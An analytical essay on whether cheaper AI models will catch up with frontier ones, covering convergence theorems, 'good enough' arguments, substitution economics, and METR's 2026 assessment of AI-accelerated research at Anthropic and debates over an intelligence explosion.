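The researchers removed known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. The largest historical gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design grows with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. For models trained with 10^16 operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have reduced the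 compute needed by only a factor of 20, or a factor of roughly 1.3 a year.

As an extreme case, suppose the follower's algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.3 a year while the leader's still improve by a factor of 2.8. The gap in loss then peaks at 0.43 instead of 0.20, and is still 0.32 after ten years. It does eventually close, and Fogelson and colleagues show that their long-run results still hold if algorithmic gains grow with scale. The evidence for such gains is also limited, since the largest models in the experiments had under 30 million parameters and any results for larger models are extrapolated.

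A leader can also keep its best methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looks for signs of this in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from compute, from progress that everybody shared, and from the company that made it. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the best models' scores. Shared progress made compute about 7.5 times as effective over the period, slightly faster than 2.8 times a year. Both findings favour the convergence model, in which the leader's only advantage is its budget.

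Company methods mattered more for small models, where the most efficient developers needed up to 61 times less compute than the least efficient. So the cheap model that comes closest to the best one may well come from a company with excellent private methods, perhaps even the leading company. The data end before most reasoning models came out, so they provide little evidence about private reinforcement learning methods.

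### Paying for longer reasoning

Someone who only uses models catches up faster than someone who trains them, according to Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson. They consider a user who always pays one cent per million tokens. On their cautious estimate, the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year, so each year the user can run a model that is effectively nine times larger. A developer would normally train a model nine times larger with 81 times the compute, and better algorithms add another factor of 2.8. The effective compute behind the user's model therefore grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader's. Before long the user can afford the best model. They acknowledge that they count some of the progress twice, but even 81-fold growth would be enough for the user to catch up.

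This assumes that both models answer directly. If the leader's model writes a hundred times as many tokens before answering, each task costs far more even at the same price per token. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson reply that extra inference may act like extra training compute, in which case the leader only moves further along the same flattening curve. Fogelson and colleagues similarly extend their theorems to inference. Even if a model makes many attempts at a problem and each one is checked, its success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a smaller budget eventually does as well as a larger one. They leave open what happens when the leader's training and inference budgets grow together.

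Toby Ord thinks inference will account for a growing share of progress. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compared OpenAI's reasoning models and found that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He concludes that companies will soon find such increases in training impractical, so most further gains from reinforcement learning will require longer and more expensive reasoning. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he asks whether rising costs are also behind METR's trend. If so, a user with a fixed budget per task will not get the full benefit of a better model, however cheap each token becomes.

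Most of the evidence on costs goes against Ord. An analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found that the cost of a successful run relative to human labour has not risen from one frontier model to the next. Even with spending on each task capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and that Ord had little data on reinforcement learning. So users with small inference budgets still seem to benefit from gains at the frontier. But the Redwood analysis covers frontier models run cheaply, and a small model with the same budget might do much worse.

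### How long the long run is

In the headline of its brief on the convergence argument, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) claimed that low-budget models could "soon" match high-budget ones. Neither theorem supports "soon", because both establish where the gap ends up if the two developers' compute keeps growing at different exponential rates, but not when it gets there. On any bounded measure, two models that start at the same level must move apart before they converge, and on difficult tasks that can take years.

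Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's data, using a seven-month doubling time for the leader's time horizon and a follower that was level with the leader when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In their calculation, the gap in success rates on four-minute tasks peaked at about 10 percentage points in early 2025. It peaks at about 34 points in late 2026 on one-hour tasks, and at about 47 points around the end of 2027 on four-hour tasks. The gap in time horizon keeps growing throughout. The researchers describe these figures as stylised estimates, not forecasts, but the figures still illustrate how the gap in success rates peaks later and at a higher level on longer tasks.

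The leader's spending cannot keep growing as the model assumes for long either. In the worked example, a training run would cost the leader about $195 billion in year 15 and more than $100 trillion in year 20, which is roughly the world's annual economic output. Once the leader's budget stops growing, shared progress still closes the gap on every bounded measure. On time horizon, the leader would stay ahead by a roughly constant multiple instead of an increasing one.

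In practice, followers usually raise their budgets, and many also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both help them stay closer to the leader than the example suggests. However, the example's ten years began in 2017, when by the paper's estimate $1,000 could still pay for a leading model, so most of the convergence it shows has already happened. If a developer matched the leader in December 2026 and then froze its budget, the same formula predicts that the gap in loss would widen until the spring of 2030.

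## The view that most work will soon need nothing better

People who hold the third view think cheap models will soon do most tasks so well that a better model would add nothing. Few customers would then pay for further capability.

In *When will language models be good enough?*, the computer scientist Colin Raffel (2026) compares language models to airliners. In the 1960s, after years of rising speeds, Boeing treated the 747 as a sideline to the supersonic airliner it was developing. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747, because crossing the Atlantic in half the time was not worth the extra cost and noise. Raffel wonders whether improvements to language models will also stop being worth the cost, since training costs rise about fivefold a year. He suggests that someone who wants a taco recipe does not need a model that can settle the conjectures of the mathematician Paul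 Erdős.

Raffel also retells a story from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Fable, an Anthropic model, to fix a small display bug. Fable built its own system to run the app and take screenshots, and eventually changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done better, and that the extra capability mainly let the user be lazy. This understates the value of saving the user effort a little, because somebody has to set up the right tools, and an hour of a programmer's time can cost more than running a wasteful model.

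The comparison with airliners has a weakness too, because the price of AI capability falls quickly. Raffel himself cites Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or shrinks roughly 23-fold in three years. Passengers would still like to cross the Atlantic in half the time, but not at the price of a supersonic flight. If that price had fallen as fast, most of us would probably fly supersonic. People who won't pay for the best model today may still want its capabilities once they are cheap.

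In May 2026, Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, made the case more bluntly in Fast Company Middle East's *The era of ‘good enough’ AI has arrived*: "You don't need Nobel scientist intelligence to appeal a parking ticket." He compared the best models to an 8K television, which most viewers can hardly tell from a 4K one.

### Most of the work or most of the money

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, expects about 80% of AI workloads to move within 12 to 18 months to models up to 99% cheaper than the best, according to BeInCrypto's *What Will Be AI’s Biggest Bottleneck?* (2026). He made this prediction in April 2026 or later, so his deadline falls between spring 2027 and mid-2028. Coinbase has since switched to cheap Chinese models, as The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* reports.

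Armstrong expects the other 20%, such as scientific research and agents that direct other agents, to stay on frontier models. That work could still account for most spending on AI. Suppose a company spends $100 on AI, spread evenly over 100 jobs, and moves 80 of them to a model that costs 99% less. Those 80 jobs now cost 80 cents and the other 20 still cost $20, so 96% of the new bill goes to frontier models. But the companies that sell frontier models would earn only a fifth of what they earned before, unless their customers found more hard work for the models to do. Armstrong seems to think customers will, since he sees no practical limit to the demand for intelligence and expects energy and chips to run short first.

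In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that small models can do much of an agent's work because it is routine. Many steps consist of choosing a tool and filling in its fields in a fixed format. A developer can train a small model for one such step in a few hours on a graphics card, using records of how a large model handled it. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites Belcak and colleagues' estimate that small models could handle 40–70% of the calls to large models in three open-source agents. It also describes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to choose among software tools, that beat one with 402 billion at that task.

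These are shares of calls, however, and a job can fail on any single call. If an agent makes 50 calls and 30 are routine, a small model can handle those 30, but the customer still needs a model good enough for the other 20. Belcak and colleagues accept this and recommend using a large model sparingly, for steps that need general reasoning.

### When something other than intelligence is scarce

The economic version of the third view rests on the point that work usually takes more than thinking. In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording gives the example of a baseball player. However clever the player is, some balls are too fast or too far away for him because his arms and legs can only move so quickly.

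The effect is easy to see in a small example. Let K be the cognitive input to some piece of work and P the physical input:

output = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/P)

Both inputs start at 1, so output is 1. If the AI improves while P stays fixed, a tenfold rise in K shrinks the first term from 0.5 to 0.05 and raises output to 1/0.55, or about 1.82. As K rises without limit, the first term approaches zero, but the second stays at 0.5, so output can never exceed 2.

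This result depends on how easily one input can stand in for the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The formula above has an elasticity of 0.5. It is one case of a more general formula, in which r sets the elasticity at 1/(1 − r):

output = (0.5 × K^r + 0.5 × P^r)^(1/r)

| Elasticity | Output at K = 10 | Output at K = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
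| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 1.33 | 3.72 | 18.8 | none |

The ceiling exists only when the elasticity is below 1, when economists call the inputs complements. Schools are an example. Pupils in districts that taught remotely during the pandemic did significantly worse, which suggests that recorded lessons can't fully replace a teacher in the room. If they could, better lessons could keep improving education without more teachers.

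It may take a long time to find out which row of the table describes the economy. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) works through a similar case in which AI becomes twice as efficient. Output rises from 10 to 14.83 with an elasticity of 5, and from 10 to 13.33 with an elasticity of 0.5. This difference is fairly small, and it becomes clear only after AI's efficiency doubles several more times.

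### Kording and Marinescu's model

In *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, a 2025 Brookings working paper, Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu apply this formula to a whole economy. They divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers work that needs a body or someone's presence. Surgery and classroom teaching therefore count as physical, however much thought they take.

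In Kording and Marinescu's model, AI replaces people easily in intelligence tasks, but machines replace them much less easily in physical ones. Workers can move freely between the two sectors. Because AI grows much faster than the number of workers, buildings and machines, they treat those as fixed in most of their simulations. They set the elasticity of substitution between the sectors at 0.6, so output has a ceiling no matter how much AI there is.

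Even with a ceiling on output, an economy could grow several times larger under Kording and Marinescu's assumptions before it ran out of uses for more intelligence. They give the physical sector a weight of 0.2 in the formula, compared with 0.5 in the example above. If both sectors start at 1, that puts the ceiling at about 11 times the initial output. With a weight of 0.35, the highest they test, it is still almost five times. Neither figure is a forecast, because they chose the baseline weight to illustrate a pattern in wages and did not estimate it from data.

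AI affects wages in two ways as it takes over intelligence tasks. Cheap intelligence raises physical workers' pay by making them more productive, but people who leave office work compete for physical jobs, which pushes that pay down. With a fixed amount of AI, the first effect is larger initially and the second is larger later, so wages rise and then fall. Kording and Marinescu also simulate an economy that automates all its intelligence tasks within five years while the amount of AI doubles every six months. In that simulation, wages rise throughout the transition and eventually level off.

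If the two sectors can replace each other more easily, with an elasticity of 1.33, and AI doubles every two years, wages fall before automation is complete but can later grow without limit. Complementarity between the sectors therefore limits output growth but tends to protect workers during the transition.

The argument depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu take their value from studies of how machines and workers replace each other in American manufacturing. They also point out that the productivity of research has fallen by 8–10% a year, and that computers and communications technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual growth. Both facts are consistent with diminishing returns to extra intelligence, but they could also mean that discoveries are getting harder to make, in which case a much better researcher, human or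 not, might still make them.

One reader of Kording's essay objected that robots may be held back mainly by a lack of intelligence, so better AI would expand the physical sector too. Kording and Marinescu reply in their paper that robots get cheaper far more slowly than AI does. If robots did take over some physical work, they add, one could redefine the sectors so that everything machines do belongs to a single sector. The model would still work, but the ceiling would rise each time machines took over another physical task.

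The model also doesn't show that cheap AI models are enough, because that depends on how far along the curve they already are. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, if a cheap AI model supplies K = 1 and the best one supplies K = 10, using the best one raises output by 82%. If they supply 10 and 100, the gain is only 9%. But even a 9% gain in a factory's output may be worth far more than the difference in price between two AI subscriptions.

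### Three kinds of ceiling

There is a limit to how well some tasks can be done. A better model can't improve an invoice that is already correct, for example. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds something similar in image recognition, where most of the systems it examines already get diminishing returns from extra data, compute and parameters. The returns diminish more slowly on harder tasks, so cheap models should reach the limit on easy work first.

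A model reaches the ceiling on invoices only when it gets them right practically every time, and its average quality is a poor guide to whether it does. In the economist Joshua Gans's model, as Econlib describes it, scaling AI raises average performance but leaves unexpected errors. A legal assistant may trust an AI system that handles 95% of contracts brilliantly and then miss its mistake in a routine clause. Max Weinbach, an analyst quoted by Fast Company Middle East, accepts that running a cheap model six times to get one right answer may cost practically nothing, but he thinks almost every user would rather pay $20 a month to be nearly sure of a right answer the first time. A program can test six attempts at a piece of code, but a person has to read all six attempts at a contract.

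Other tasks are limited by something that intelligence can't supply. A new drug has to be tested on patients, and Kording notes that the supply of human subjects grows slowly. A better model can still help by making better use of them. Suppose a hospital group has enough patients for ten trials a year, and one drug in ten works. A model that picks more promising candidates might raise that to three in ten, which would give the group three useful drugs a year from the same number of patients. Even better models could raise the number further, up to ten.

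How firm such a limit is depends on whether AI can get around it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that if compute is finite, people may keep a physical task merely because automating it costs too much. If compute grows without limit, the paper's argument that people keep working requires at least one essential physical task that can't be automated at any cost.

In research, security and competition, there is no evident point at which better AI stops being useful. A solved research problem usually raises new ones, and how good a company's defences need to be depends on who is attacking. A better model isn't always decisive, though. Raffel mentions an AI worm, a self-spreading program, that reportedly ran on a rather mediocre local model inside a sophisticated harness. Even so, a model that is good enough against one opponent may not be good enough against another who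 has the same harness and a better model.

A task that needs only a competent model can also become one where a stronger model helps. For Azhar's parking ticket, any competent appeal letter seems to be enough while a tired official reads it. But if the city starts using a strong model to find holes in appeals, the driver may want a stronger one too. Both sides could then pay more every year without changing the number of successful appeals. Competition can therefore keep demand for the best models high even when society gains little from their improvement.

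### Rare excellence

Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues that value comes from rare, excellent work. *Lessons from Dean W. Ball* lists him as Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI, which sells frontier models, so he has an interest in the matter. Still, his argument shows a weakness in the case for cheap models, which tends to treat all tasks as equally valuable. A drug company may write a million emails for every important discovery but earn most of its profits from the discovery. If so, a model that is slightly better at finding drugs could be worth a great deal, even if it is no better at email.

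For this to favour frontier models, quantity must be a poor substitute for quality. A thousand adequate attempts may be enough to get a good slogan, because anyone can pick the best from a list. They are less likely to produce a proof that requires an idea none of them contains. The excellence must also come from intelligence rather than luck, connections or money. Kording and Marinescu offer some evidence against this. Among the top 3% of earners in one study, those who earned more had slightly lower cognitive ability. But that compares people within a fairly narrow range, so it is weak evidence about a model that could do what none of them can.

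### Thresholds

Progress can also be worth little for years and then suddenly a lot. In *Gradually, then Suddenly*, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, gives the example of digital cameras. They were a niche product until their resolution roughly matched a typical Polaroid's, and within a couple of years they dominated the market. A company that judged the value of more pixels from sales before that point would have badly underestimated it. After that point, more pixels presumably mattered less and less to people taking holiday snaps, so the example also supports the view that improvements add little once a product is good enough for most uses.

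In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests that an AI system able to do tasks above some threshold length might be able to imitate any combination of people working for any length of time. He notes that people divide large projects into pieces that fit a day, a week or a quarter, and hand them to each other. Going from a day to a month could then matter much more than going from an hour to a day. Barak does not say where the threshold lies.

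He also shows how better AI can raise the ceiling in the complements example. Suppose AI does a share of the work at very high speed and people do the rest, a share u, at the old speed. If AI is λ times as productive as people, total productivity is:

1 / (u + (1 − u)/λ)

When u is one half, this reduces to the earlier formula, and even an infinitely fast AI can only double productivity. But if a better model can also do half of the work that was left for people, u falls to a quarter and the ceiling rises to fourfold. If u falls to a tenth, the ceiling is tenfold. A faster or cheaper version of the same AI raises λ, which brings productivity closer to the existing ceiling, while a more capable AI can raise that ceiling by reducing u.

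If the share left to people fell fourfold every year, the ceiling would double every six months. Barak calls this assumption very aggressive and arguably unrealistic. He thinks a yearly fall by a factor of 1.1 may be more reasonable, in which case the ceiling would take about seven years to double. He adds that automation has been slow and steady over the past 80 years, so even an exponential fall would depart from that pattern.

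Economists are divided on the same point. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several models in which the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back growth, even when AI automates research. It contrasts them with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which explosive growth is possible despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) assumes that the economic value of AI grows faster than its inputs, because AI models cross thresholds such as learning to reason or to write code. In its calibration, doubling both compute and data multiplies that value by about two and a half. This figure is assumed, not measured, so it doesn't show whether such thresholds still lie ahead.

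### Work that nobody attempts yet

Any estimate of how much work cheap models can do starts from the work people give AI today. People rarely ask for things they believe are impossible, so this work leaves out what only a better model could do. A shop owner who has never been able to afford a programmer doesn't count writing a stock system among her tasks until an agent can do it. Azhar thinks cheap AI will itself create demand for the best models, because people who get used to it will start to want things that only those models can do.

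Raffel's view therefore holds only if new uses arrive slowly or are mostly ones that cheap models can handle. Tasks with ceilings must also make up most of what customers would pay for, so it is not enough for simple jobs like emails and invoices to be a large majority by number. People on the other side have to assume that models still have valuable thresholds to reach, and can reach them before patients, laboratories or regulators become the main constraint.

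They also need the advantage to last long enough to recover the cost of training. Raffel cites leaked documents that suggest OpenAI spends roughly $10 billion on training. If cheap models could do the same new work a year later, customers would have to pay the company at least $10 billion more than the cost of running the model within that year for it to break even. A developer could therefore lose money on each frontier model even if new tasks made the model valuable.

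## The view that agents will keep improving

People who hold the fourth view expect agents to complete ever longer and harder projects with less supervision. AI has kept improving while its methods changed, and developers have found ways to train models that don't depend on more human text. More recently, AI has begun to speed up AI research. Some people think this will lead to runaway growth, but agents could keep improving for years without it.

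### The argument from trend

Pre-training stopped yielding much at OpenAI after GPT-4, but reasoning models became the new source of progress, and time horizons kept growing at least as fast as before. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled that there had been fairly good arguments for expecting eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Progress was instead perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jump.

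Companies move money and researchers to whichever method currently improves AI performance most, which may be why the overall trend is steadier than the progress of any one method. If so, a plateau would require several methods to stop producing gains at about the same time.

The fact that the trend has lasted this long supports only modest confidence that it will continue. Suppose we know nothing about how long such trends last, and have no reason to think we are near the beginning or end of this one. Then a trend that has run for T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t years. A trend that began in 2019 has run for 7 years, so its chance of lasting another 4, through 2030, is 7/11, or 64%.

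But we know that spending on compute grew enormously while this trend lasted and can't keep growing at that rate. A trend that held while compute quadrupled every year is weak evidence about a year in which compute grows by 50%. This is probably the best objection to the argument from trend. People who expect agents to keep improving have two answers to it. One is that models can now learn from something other than human text, and the other is that AI can make research itself more productive.

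### Learning from tasks that a program can check

In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a developer can make new exercises almost without limit. For example, a developer can start with a working program that has 1,000 functions and a set of tests, delete one function, have the model write a replacement, and run the tests to score the attempt. Doing this for each function in turn gives 1,000 exercises, and deleting two functions at a time gives almost 500,000 more, many of them harder.

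In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25% since the start of the year, and the best score on FrontierMath from about 10% to 25%. These gains came largely without bigger training runs. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. The explanation that best fitted the data was that reasoning models had brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, though several other curves fitted nearly as well.

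Users can also afford much longer reasoning than they buy now. Redwood Research estimates that running a frontier model on tasks at its 50% horizon costs roughly 3% as much as paying a person to do them. A customer could therefore spend about 30 times as much on such a task before the model became as expensive as the person.

Some of the speed of improvement may be temporary. In a hypothetical example, a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning. Its total compute grows fourfold a year, while its reinforcement learning compute grows 40-fold. Reinforcement learning's share rises to 10% after one year and 100% after two, and from then on its compute can grow only as fast as the total. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings the same improvement, the yearly gain from it then falls by more than half. Progress would slow but not stop, after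 a period in which the trend looked unusually strong.

### How far a careful forecaster was off

Ajeya Cotra forecasts AI progress and now works at METR. On 14 January 2026, she predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5.

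Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By March, Cotra thought her January forecast was much too conservative and that the horizon would probably pass 100 hours by December (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

Growth from 5 hours to 24 in the 13 months after Opus 4.5 came out would have meant doubling roughly every six months, whereas reaching 100 hours in that time means doubling every three. A bell curve fitted to her January percentiles on a logarithmic scale puts the chance of a horizon over 100 hours at only about 1%. She had already allowed for somewhat faster progress than the long-run trend, so a forecaster who merely extended the trend would have been further off.

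The new guess is hard to check. METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably, which makes it hard to distinguish a good model from a better one using these tasks. Cotra doubted that METR could produce enough harder tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year.

She also doubts that the measure will keep its meaning, because a month-long software project, unlike an hour of debugging, is easy to divide into pieces. Like Barak, she suggests that once agents can handle tasks of a certain length, perhaps 80 hours, they may be able to work on projects of any size. She thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But it could work for a surprisingly large class of software, and agents would then move from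 week-long to year-long tasks much faster than from hour-long to week-long ones.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, which assessed Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews and withheld a small number of items.

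METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method adds a good deal of uncertainty that the interval leaves out. The lowest estimate would mean hardly any acceleration.

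Anthropic has three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that the public models alone would also fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

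METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute kept growing, but no faster than before. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, a company whose compute grows fourfold a year would need sixteenfold yearly growth to double its rate of improvement through compute alone.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises the reasoning that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025 but could not explain why it lasted. But according to Epoch AI, reasoning models improved faster than their predecessors for well over a year, so a new method can raise the pace for a long time without AI doing the research. METR may have had a good answer to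 this in the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain that staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In February, the median reported gain with Opus 4.6 was a factor of two. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, accepts that the reported gains are rising fast but doubts their size, because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic also reports a more objective measure, the amount of code merged per day. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

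Even if the factor of 12 were right, overall progress would only have doubled, because research also needs experiments, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for chips to run it. METR heard that most of the gain came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

### What METR could not settle

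METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. This is direct evidence against the view that scaling is running out, at least for one company and one year. But METR is not confident in its assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

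Outsiders cannot check the assessment either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster. This is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it means the public must rely on METR's judgement for the finding that matters most to this dispute.

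METR did at least reach a different judgement from Anthropic's. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which it had promised stronger safeguards. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In a companion review, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

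Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that starts behind can gain quickly by adopting what others already know, and its pace is then weak evidence of how fast the frontier is moving. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also warns that it may have overestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to why Anthropic's growth was unusually low between 2023 and 2025.

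If 1.4 were the right figure for Anthropic too, its earlier rate would have to be about 36% higher than METR measured. That correction is large but not absurd, and the field would still be moving 40% faster than before. METR also lists reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

The finding covers well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure what the acceleration means for broader and vaguer work.

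### What agents achieve on a research budget

An overall rate of progress doesn't show how much agents could do by themselves. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are more cost-effective than agents at a research problem. The costs include human labour, the agent's inference and the compute for experiments.

METR illustrated the idea with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. METR had already classified the 77 records that people and agents set between May 2024 and March 2026. The contest resembles real AI research, and its long history gives a rough idea of what progress costs. In July, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour.

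Suppose human costs stay at that level, and an agent gains 2% for the first $1,000 but must quadruple its spending to double its gain.

| Budget | Gain from people | Gain from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 2% |
| $4,000 | 1.6% | 4% |
| $25,000 | 10% | 10% |
| $100,000 | 40% | 20% |

The expenditure horizon is $25,000. If a new agent gained 3% for the first $1,000 and its returns diminished in the same way, the horizon would rise to about $56,000. A 50% improvement at every budget would therefore more than double the amount of research that is cheaper to give to agents.

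The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the early results as underwhelming but notes that the newest models could change that. The results should carry some weight because the contest suits agents well, with a precise goal and a program that can check every attempt. But they are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic, where agents mostly sped up the work of people who still chose what to try.

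### Can the loop sustain itself?

Better AI could speed up AI research, which could in turn produce still better AI. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. The futurist Ramez Naam disagrees, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

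His most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens. However, tokens are a poor measure of research labour, because a researcher can use a hundred times as many by letting a model reason for longer about the same experiment. Experiments also vary in value, and one well-chosen experiment may be worth ten bad ones. The figures show that a large rise in AI activity can produce a small rise in experiments, but not how much faster OpenAI's models improved.

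A simplified loop makes it possible to compare Naam's estimate with METR's. Suppose that every unit of progress makes AI a better researcher and thereby adds x further units. Those add x² more, and so on. If x is below 1, the total is:

total progress = 1 / (1 − x)

If x reaches 1, the total has no limit. Naam estimates that x is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop would make progress 11 to 25% faster. METR's figures imply a higher x. If AI accounts for 80% of a 90% acceleration, it alone raises the pace by about 70%, which corresponds to an x of 0.41. On this crude comparison, the loop at Anthropic is two to four times as strong as Naam thought, but less than half as strong as it would need to be for progress to accelerate without limit.

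The comparison assumes that x is constant and that the loop has already had its full effect. If AI's contribution is still growing, x is higher than 0.41, and it should rise further as agents take over work that people do now. One of Naam's arguments, published less than six weeks before METR's study, was that there were no signs of acceleration, but now there are, at least at Anthropic. He acknowledged that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

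Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper that Naam disputes, thinks METR's findings make it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). A doubling of the pace without a shortage of compute for experiments rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. But compute could still hold research back later, and some algorithms may prove useful only in larger training runs.

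Progress also depends on how long each generation of AI takes to build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that truly runaway growth requires this time to shrink rapidly toward zero. If the first generation takes six months to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year. But if a training run can never take less than a month, there can be at most 12 generations a year, so progress might be extremely fast but would not be unlimited.

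### A billion agents

Companies can also run many copies of an agent at once. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many hours. Naam replies in a second essay that we can't tell from the number of agents what each of them contributed. To find out, one would have to see how far the same model got with a hundred agents, or with one.

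He argues that extra agents mainly speed up work and do much less to help solve harder problems. Experiments with larger teams suggest that the gain is at best logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, and that it may level off. Models that predict an intelligence explosion assume a much larger gain. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, as Naam describes it, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers.

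Naam then extends the experimental curves from 100 agents to a billion, and this is the weakest part of his argument. In another invented example, three curves show how performance grows with the number of agents, starting at 1 for a single agent.

| Shape of the curve | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (exponent 0.1) | 1.26 | 1.58 | 7.94 |
| Logarithmic | 1.29 | 1.58 | 3.63 |
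| Levelling off | 1.33 | 1.58 | 2.39 |

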